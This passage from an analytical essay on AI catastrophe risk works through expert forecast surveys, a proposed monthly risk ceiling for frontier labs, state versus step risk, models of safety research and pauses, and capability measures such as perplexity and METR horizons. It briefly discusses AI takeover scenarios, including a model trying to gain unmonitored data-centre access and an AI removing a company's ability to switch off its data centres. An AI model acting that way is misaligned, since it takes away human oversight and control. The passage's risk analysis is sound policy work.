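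An F-N curve also leaves out any deaths that faster progress might prevent. Between 2030 and 2050, the annual risk of catastrophe differs between the two scenarios by about 0.16 percentage points, or at least 1.3 million expected deaths a year if each catastrophe kills more than 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts from the panel's next wave. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress, a difference of about 1.15 million deaths that year.

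### A smaller event and a two-point curve

Wave 9 also included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament, so past accuracy is little help in choosing between their forecasts.

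Both groups think such an event, if it happens, has a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, assuming their answers about timing refer to events before the end of 2050.

| Period | Chance by the end of the period | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 31% | 5.1% |
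| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | 4.0% |

The logarithm in the formula makes a bigger difference here than it did for catastrophes. Dividing 62% by 24.5 years gives 2.5% a year, but a 62% chance over that period requires a constant rate of 3.9% a year.

The two events give two rough points on a time-indexed curve. The forecast for the smaller event does not assume a scenario, so the matching catastrophe rates are in the last row of the earlier table.

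| Period | Smaller event, per year | Catastrophe, per year |
|---|---|---|
| To about 2030 | 3.0% | 0.07% |
| About 2030 to 2050 | 4.2% | 0.09% |

(The first period ends in 2031 for the smaller event and in 2030 for catastrophes.)

In both periods, the smaller event is nearly 50 times as frequent as the catastrophe, so the curve moves up slightly after 2030 but its slope changes little. If both points referred to deaths alone, a straight line between them on logarithmic axes would have a slope of about -0.23, meaning that a tenfold increase in deaths would make events only about 1.7 times rarer.

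The survey does not show that the curve is straight. A straight line would put the rate of events with at least 100,000 deaths at about 0.5% a year before 2030. Because an F-N curve can never rise with N, the two points establish only that the rate is between 0.07% and 3%. For comparison, the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% in the institute's second biological survey, before respondents learned the result of the laboratory trial. This is a weak check on the line because it includes outbreaks with no AI involvement and excludes AI disasters that are not outbreaks.

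The first point also mixes deaths with money, since either 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasting project treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equally severe. At that rate of $2.2 million per death, $100 billion equals about 45,000 deaths, roughly 900 times the 50-death threshold. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and either could cost $100 billion without killing 50 people.

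The rate for events with 50 or more deaths is therefore no higher than the 3% to 5% in the table, which matters when comparing it with a criterion line that counts only deaths. If half of the events qualified only through their cost, the first point would be half as high. The slope would still be about -0.19, barely changed, because the two points are more than seven powers of ten apart.

### Medians from different people

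As in the biological surveys, the medians may come from different people. Consider three invented forecasters under rapid progress.

| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 0.19% |
| B | 5% | 6% | 0.02% |
| C | 9% | 30% | 0.52% |
| Calculated from the median forecasts | 5% | 10% | 0.11% |

The medians match the panel's, but none of the three respondents in the table has a rate of 0.11%, and the median of their individual rates is 0.19%. A better method would be to calculate a rate for each respondent and then take the median, as the institute did for AI's share of all catastrophic risk.

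Medians also give little weight to forecasters with extreme views. If nine forecasters say 0.3% and a tenth says 10%, the median is 0.3% and the average is about 1.3%. The gap between median and average could be large for this panel, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes roughly half of the total variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts.

The scenarios provide another test, because a consistent forecaster's overall probability of catastrophe must equal the average of their probabilities under slow, moderate and rapid progress, weighted by how likely they consider each scenario. In *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave 39% to slow, 14% to rapid and 47% to moderate. Either set of weights can be used to calculate the risk under moderate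 progress that would fit the other medians.

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (median expert) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Moderate, from the panel's earlier weights | 0.10% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Moderate, from the economists' weights | 0.27% | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| Rapid (median expert) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

All the calculated figures lie between the slow and rapid forecasts, so one person could consistently hold all the medians. This is a loose test, because both sets of weights come from earlier surveys and switching from one set to the other nearly triples the moderate figure for 2030.

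The weights may also be out of date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts both expected AI to improve too slowly. In an example from the panel, the median expert predicted in spring 2026 that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey.

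Suppose a forecaster who started with the panel's weights now gives 60% to rapid progress, 35% to moderate and 5% to slow. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would rise from 0.3% to about 0.64%, even if the risk in each scenario stayed the same. Keeping the scenario forecasts separate lets an analyst make this correction without a new survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its AI forecasters a narrower version of this question. It told each model to assume that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. Under this assumption, the forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The effect is smaller than that of moving from slow to rapid progress, as expected from a much milder assumption. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among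 the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, whose successes so far have mostly been on ordinary questions.

### Time to adapt and warning events

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of the world's population. Some expected earlier, smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules.

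The two-point curve gives this argument some support. If about one in 50 events of at least the smaller size is a catastrophe, and an event's size does not depend on its place in the sequence, the first has a 98% chance of not being one. Governments would then probably get at least one warning. But a power failure caused by faulty AI software might teach them little about preventing an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems.

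Governments may also restrict AI releases before any such disaster. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

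Forecasters also disagreed about what counts as AI risk. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without AI. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as largely separate from AI.

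Based on the medians, the speed of AI progress seems to have little effect on the non-AI risk. Under rapid progress, a 15% total risk minus a 10% AI risk leaves about 5%. Under slow progress, the AI risk is 2%, or 30% of the total, so the total is about 6.7% and the non-AI risk is again about 5%. But part of the disagreement over AI's share may be about definitions, because someone who counts any AI-assisted pandemic as an AI catastrophe will attribute more of the same total to AI than someone who does not.

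### Cybercrime losses by 2031

The panel's cybercrime forecasts will be much easier to check. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The table gives the median expert's forecasts of the same figure.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

By 2031, forecast losses are 52% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, a far smaller gap than for catastrophes. The experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more under rapid progress. Many respondents expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to increase fraud.

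Reported cybercrime losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and grew by about 27% a year up to 2025. The median expert's forecasts imply slower average growth from 2025 to 2031, at about 14% a year under slow progress and 22% under rapid progress, in which AI surpasses the best humans.

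## A monthly risk ceiling, and risk per step of capability

The expert panel forecast the total chance of a catastrophe by a given year, from which an analyst can calculate the yearly rate. A regulator could instead start with a limit on the rate and calculate the total it allows. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios of AI progress, proposes such a limit for American AI companies in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026).

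Under the proposal, the government would choose several outside organisations as risk assessors and give them the same access to each company as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from a company's operations over a coming period, chiefly the chance that AI systems irreversibly take control from humans. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

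Because the limit applies to risk and not to capability, a company near it could slow down, monitor its models more closely, withdraw one that misbehaves, or switch to a safer but less efficient design. The AI Futures Project considers this limit the best in principle of its four options. The others are a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research.

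### Where 1% a month comes from

The AI Futures Project derives its figure from a worked example with three companies at the frontier. The example runs from when AI can fully automate coding to when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The risk limit lowers that chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

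The post does not show the arithmetic, but the formula that links a hazard rate to a cumulative probability comes close to its answer. A 40% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of -ln(0.6), or 0.51. Divided among three companies over 18 months, that is

0.51 / (3 × 18) = 0.0095 per company per month

or a little under 1%. The same calculation for a 75% chance gives 2.6%.

However, 18 months is how long the period would last at full speed, and the limit is meant to slow companies down. If it stretched the period to 30 months, each company could incur only 0.57% risk a month for the total to stay at 40%. But the AI Futures Project expects less risk in the early months than in the later ones, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the average.

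A limit for each company does not cap the total risk from all companies either. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe if every company runs the full 1% risk every month.

| Duration | One company | Three companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% | 30% | 45% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% | 60% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% | 78% |

Three companies each at the limit would together create about a 30% chance of catastrophe in a year. The FAA's risk limit for each rocket flight has the same weakness, since it does not restrict the number of flights.

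### Why the limit is so high

The AI Futures Project calls its own figure of 1% a month enormously high and compares it with aviation, where the FAA allows at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit. The event would also be far worse than a plane crash, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future or die out.

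The project accepts the figure because it asks how much the United States could reduce the risk by acting alone. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, and it sets the limit at what those companies could achieve in that time. The limit could be stricter if China adopted similar rules, or looser if China sped up. Even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is changing so fast. A company might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model caught trying to gain unmonitored access to a data centre, and assessors would need to be confident that the company would follow those plans.

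The AI Futures Project also lists several weaknesses. The estimates are subjective, so a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes, and nobody could prove that an assessor was biased. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe. The limit rewards low risk in the coming period, so it may do little for research that makes AI safer in the long run. It may also miss harm that a company causes indirectly, for example when a competitor steals or copies its model.

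Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover, since one could happen gradually. The AI Futures Project's possible markers range from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. The later markers are clearer, but by the time they appear, governments may have lost the power to respond. The project considers all existing outside assessments lacking in some way. METR's risk report, for example, does not include the numerical risk estimates that the proposal would require.

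### Risk from time and risk from progress

A monthly limit treats risk as building up over time. If most of the danger comes from each new advance, a company could meet the limit by spreading the same advances over more months, without changing the total risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risk and step risk in his book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's entry. State risk comes from being in a particular situation and grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as training a model whose properties nobody yet knows. *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on part of the book, explains that Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it.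 This was a large part of why he saw fast progress in computer hardware as mostly undesirable.

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, worked out how the speed of progress affects each kind of risk. Suppose first that the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. If technology advances at speed v, the time spent at each level is proportional to 1/v, so

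total state risk = sum over levels of (yearly hazard at that level) / v

If the yearly hazard stays the same, passing through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast halves the cumulative hazard. At a hazard of 1% a year, a civilisation that takes 50 years has a 39% chance of catastrophe, and one that takes 25 years has a 22% chance. Faster progress may lower the total risk even if it raises next year's hazard by bringing more dangerous technology sooner.

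This result depends on the hazard eventually falling towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed of progress. The same is true if progress stops at a level where some hazard remains.

The result also requires every relevant technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule. Speeding up only the dangerous technology can then reduce a good chance of long-term survival to zero. Many arguments for slowing AI similarly assume that safety research or new laws take a fixed amount of time.

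The risk per step of capability depends on how the yearly hazard rises with the speed of progress, v. If the yearly hazard is proportional to v^z, the hazard per unit of progress is proportional to v^(z-1).

| How step risk rises with speed | Value of z | Effect of doubling the speed on total step risk |
|---|---|---|
| Less than proportionally | 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| Proportionally | 1 | No change |
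| More than proportionally | 2 | Doubles |

The middle case resembles Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times a player pulls the trigger, not on how quickly. Slowing down only postpones the remaining danger, while stopping altogether removes it.

Nobody has measured z for AI. It could be below 1 if one safeguard protects against many advances at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way. But z could be above 1 if testers have to divide their attention among several new models.

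When both kinds of risk are present and z is greater than 1, one speed is safer than any other. In an invented example, state risk is 1% a year and step risk is 4% × v² a year. The total for each unit of progress is then

0.01/v + 0.04v

which is lowest at v = 0.5, where it is 0.04. It rises to 0.05 at either half or double that speed. A passage from the revised paper, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, puts this more generally: the safest speed can be finite, but it is above zero whenever there is any state risk. In the abstract of that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that it may easily be high.

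Their argument for speed also relies on government policy. As people grow richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard can rise at first and then fall. In one simulation, leaping forward ten years raises the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. But the simulation assumes that governments choose the best policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse the result.

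### What happens at half speed

In the AI Futures Project's example, full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or 1.39. Ignoring any benefit from safety research, if half of this hazard is state risk and half is step risk proportional to speed, each contributes 0.69.

If companies develop AI at half speed, they spend twice as long at every level of capability, so state risk doubles to 1.39. They still take the same steps, so step risk stays at 0.69. The total is 2.08, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 87.5%.

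| Source of risk | Chance of catastrophe, full speed | Chance of catastrophe, half speed | Average monthly hazard, full speed | Average monthly hazard, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All state risk | 75% | 94% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Half state, half step | 75% | 87.5% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| All step risk | 75% | 75% | 7.7% | 3.9% |

In the middle row, the average monthly hazard falls by a quarter, but the chance of getting through safely also falls, from one in four to one in eight. A regulator who looked only at monthly figures would wrongly conclude that the slowdown had made development safer.

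Slowing down reduces the total only if people use the extra time to reduce the danger. In the middle row, they would have to cut the hazard at every level by a third just to bring the total back to 75%. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on how much protection each month of safety research provides.

### Adding safety research to the model

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines state risk, step risk and safety research in one equation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published the paper in November 2026. The monthly hazard at time t is

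λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(-S)

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the AI Futures Project's 18-month period to 1 at the end. State risk, h(F), is the monthly hazard from having a model of capability F. Step risk, k(F), is the hazard for each unit of capability gained. This definition assumes that capability has a meaningful unit. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both kinds of risk. Knowledge gained from an early model also reduces the risk from later ones.

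The numbers, including the 18 months, the 75% and 40% chances of catastrophe, the three companies and the year it would take China to catch up, come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan describes them as judgments, not estimates. His related papers use the same scenario, so their results show how the parts of the problem relate to each other but are not independent evidence that the risk is 75% or that 1% a month is achievable.

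Gan adds the assumptions that computing power doubles every six months and that, at full speed, the AI company uses 50% of it for research on more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. He also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast, covering the second half of the scale in about three months.

Three-quarters of the total hazard falls in those last three months. The monthly hazard rate rises from 0.0047 at the start of the period to 1.20 at the end. One month at the final rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

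To estimate how well safety research works, Gan assumes that the fall from 75% to 40% comes from a one-year pause at the start, during which safety research keeps its usual share and computing power doesn't grow. For the pause to have that effect, a month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. He calls this rate the fitted productivity and then asks what would happen if the true rate were lower.

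### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

The AI Futures Project wants to limit the risk without letting China take the lead. Gan treats this as two promises, that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. His ceiling is 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Full-speed development would exceed it after 13.1 months.

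A regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve the risk about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of its fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

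A stricter ceiling requires more productive research. With the AI Futures Project's example ceiling of 1% per company, or 3% for all three, the same calculation gives 19.3 months and a minimum productivity of 0.64.

These minimums assume that the company does nothing but safety research, which would leave no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that a company could carry out. Under this policy, the company devotes all its computing power to safety for the first year, then repeats the full-speed path of development a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so research that would have taken 50% of it a year earlier takes 12.5%, and the rest can go to safety. The company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value.

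| Productivity of safety research, relative to the fitted value | Can a regulator guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Gan's results leave this open |
| 0.69 or more | Yes, if all spare computing power goes to safety |
| 1.08 or more | Yes, even if safety's share returns to 5% after the first year |

At the fitted productivity, the policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance. Gan contrasts this 8% with the 75%, although the two figures assume different productivities.

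Customers would get no AI services from the company for 30 months. Gan estimates the cost at 13% of the value of five years of services. The figure is this low only because services are worth much more in the later years, when AI is better and computing power is greater. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety research would cost 4.1% of that value and leave an 8% chance of catastrophe.

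### How much total risk the ceiling allows

The low figures of 2% and 8% come mainly from the early safety research. Under the ceiling alone, the hazard could stay at 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 1 - exp(-0.0492 × 30), or 77%, slightly more than at full speed.

Gan also simulates a company that changes nothing until it reaches the ceiling. The company then slows down just enough to stay at the ceiling and moves the freed computing power into safety research. The table compares this with other policies that cause a maximum delay of about a year, all at the fitted productivity.

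| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, no delay | 75% |
| AI research may use only models at least 21 months old | 68% |
| Slow down only on reaching the ceiling | 65% |
| One-year pause, with computing power going to customers | 63% |
| One-year pause, with research computing power going to safety | 20% |
| Fixed minimum shares for customers and safety research | 16% |
| A year of safety research, then the full-speed path with spare computing power going to safety | 2% |

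The third and last policies both stay within the same ceiling, but one leaves a 65% chance of catastrophe and the other 2%. A company that waits until it reaches the ceiling has missed the months when safety research would have been cheapest and would have protected the most later development.

Gan's baseline therefore conflicts with one of the AI Futures Project's reasons for preferring a risk limit. The project argues that extra time is most valuable late, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, a month's pause helps most at the start. After about month 16, pausing with the usual share of safety research does more harm than good, because the company is holding a dangerous model and little of the risk still lies ahead.

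The disagreement depends on how safety research changes as AI improves. If its productivity triples over the period, and Gan resets the ceiling so that it still causes a one-year delay, the company that slows only at the ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10%, compared with 12% under fixed minimum shares. But a one-year pause followed by the full-speed path still works best if it starts immediately, even when productivity triples. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. The best time to start is then month 9.2, and the pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

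Weak safety research can make the ceiling counterproductive. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the fitted value, the company that slows only at the ceiling falls 52 months behind, and the chance of catastrophe is 95%. As in the half-speed example, a low monthly hazard can add up to more total risk than a high one if it lasts for many more months.

(This comparison keeps the full-speed risk at 75% by assuming that the models themselves are less dangerous when safety research is weaker. If the models are equally dangerous in both cases, the full-speed risk at a quarter of the fitted productivity is 98%, and the ceiling raises it only to 99%. At half the fitted productivity, the choice of assumption decides whether the ceiling raises or lowers the risk.)

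If safety research achieved nothing, fixed minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because development would take longer, while a one-year pause at the start would lower it by about five. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the company would later pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on step risk being proportional to speed. If step risk rose faster than speed, the faster development after the pause could raise the chance of catastrophe.

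### Limits on the total or on each step

A regulator could limit cumulative hazard directly. Gan suggests setting a budget for it, similar to Rootzén and Katz's proposal to set an acceptable chance of failure for a dike's whole life. A budget of 0.51 would hold the chance of catastrophe to 40%, however long development took. Companies would have a reason to avoid both unnecessary months at dangerous capability levels and unnecessarily risky advances. But a budget is no easier to meet than a ceiling if safety research is weak and the deadline is short.

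Another possibility is to divide the budget among steps of capability. Ten steps with a 5% chance of catastrophe each would also give a total of about 40%. The limit for each step would have to include the state risk from the time spent before the next step, or a company could stay at a dangerous level indefinitely without exceeding the limit. Equal limits would also fit Gan's scenario badly, because the hazard per unit of capability at full speed is nine times as high at the end as at the start.

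Both alternatives require assessors to forecast more than a month ahead. The monthly ceiling at least lets them update their estimates as they learn about each new model.

### When a rival keeps going

Gan's deadline represents a rival, but the rival's own AI could also cause a catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and at first gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the second country has fewer of those discoveries left to use as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

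In this version, a monthly ceiling in the leading country lowers the risk from that country's AI but raises the risk for the world if the rival keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, which lets the rival catch up when both have highly capable AI. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. A risk assessment that covered only American companies would leave out the risk from the rival's AI.

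If both countries agree to pause, the agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. Their computing power keeps growing, so either could secretly resume research and advance faster than before. In the scenario, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later, although neither country's AI has improved. As this time shrinks, each side needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These limits also depend on assumptions about how much each country values its security.

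### Other starting estimates

Many forecasters would start from a much lower figure than 75%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress, although that question counted only catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, and a takeover might kill fewer. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%.

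He repeats his calculations with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The minimum productivities stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because he lowers the ceiling in proportion to the hazard, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018. A regulator who believed the full-speed risk was 5% would need a ceiling of about 0.06% per company to face the same conflict between risk and delay.

If the ceiling stayed at 1.6% per company, it would have little effect at the lower estimates. With a full-speed risk of 10%, the hazard would peak at about 0.09 a month and exceed the ceiling only near the end. With a full-speed risk of 5%, the hazard would peak at about 0.044 a month, and companies could develop AI at full speed without reaching the ceiling.

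The length of the period is uncertain too. The AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for it range from 9 to 18 months, and its forecasters' 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. When Gan doubles the full-speed period to 36 months, the minimum productivities fall slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59. Under the policy that starts with a year of safety research, the loss rises from 13% to 43% of five years of services, because customers would have to wait four years for any.

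## Choosing a measure of capability

Gan puts capability on a scale from 0 to 1, but a regulator would need a way to place real models on it. OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how to do that in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and suggested perplexity as a measure. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up.

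Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Anyone who draws a capability-conditional curve must also choose a measure, since F(N | c) is useful only if people can measure c.

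### Perplexity

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining:

loss = average of -ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

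A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Each of the two quantities can be calculated from the other, so the companies use the terms almost interchangeably.

Perplexity has two advantages as an index. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and so before anyone has used the finished model. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

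Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. If one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, while another treats the word as one token and gives it 1/4, both models give the whole word a probability of 1/4. But the first has a perplexity of 2 on the word, and the second has a perplexity of 4. Analysts can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. But the companies also use different test texts, and Kaplan warns that only the shapes of their two curves are comparable.

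His main objection is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a lower bound on its capability but not an upper bound.

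The gap can last for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. On the public version of the index, kept by the research group Epoch AI, those models score 126 and 152. A risk curve indexed by perplexity would have assigned them nearly the same risk. (OpenAI's graph may not fully correct for a change in how its models divide text, and the company had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.)

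Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the effect in 19 models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's index score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to them, because a cap would push companies to put more effort into improving their models in other ways.

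A curve indexed by perplexity therefore needs a date as well, or it will understate the risk from newer models.

A cap would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat on tests, because companies would want their models to look weak rather than strong. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can still be highly capable. A company could also stay under the cap without cheating by training a smaller model and using more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that a company could also use its time under the cap to find better training methods.

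These objections apply most strongly to a cap on perplexity alone. Kaplan himself describes Pachocki's proposal as a set of limits, based on loss and other measurements, that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures finished systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

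P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and a = 1, the model would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

In November 2026 METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. A horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model runs. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic contrasts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with actual use of Anthropic's coding tool, where only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR also tests models in an idealised setting, with no interruptions or real consequences.

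The horizon is a natural index for risks that require an AI system to work alone for a long time, such as a long cyberattack, automated AI research or an attempt to escape human control. It is less informative about how much AI would help a novice in a biology laboratory.

Running out of hard tasks is a constant problem. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, so 27 hours would become about 270. To measure that directly, METR would have to pay skilled people to do tasks that take them nearly seven working weeks. The horizons also depend on how fast those people work. If they took twice as long, every horizon would double, although the doubling time would stay the same. A company that wanted a low score could give the model poor tools or little time to reason.

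### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is rarely useful for long. Epoch AI estimates that models saturate a test within one to three years. MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, is a typical example. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating.

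Epoch AI's index gets round this by joining tests of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness α:

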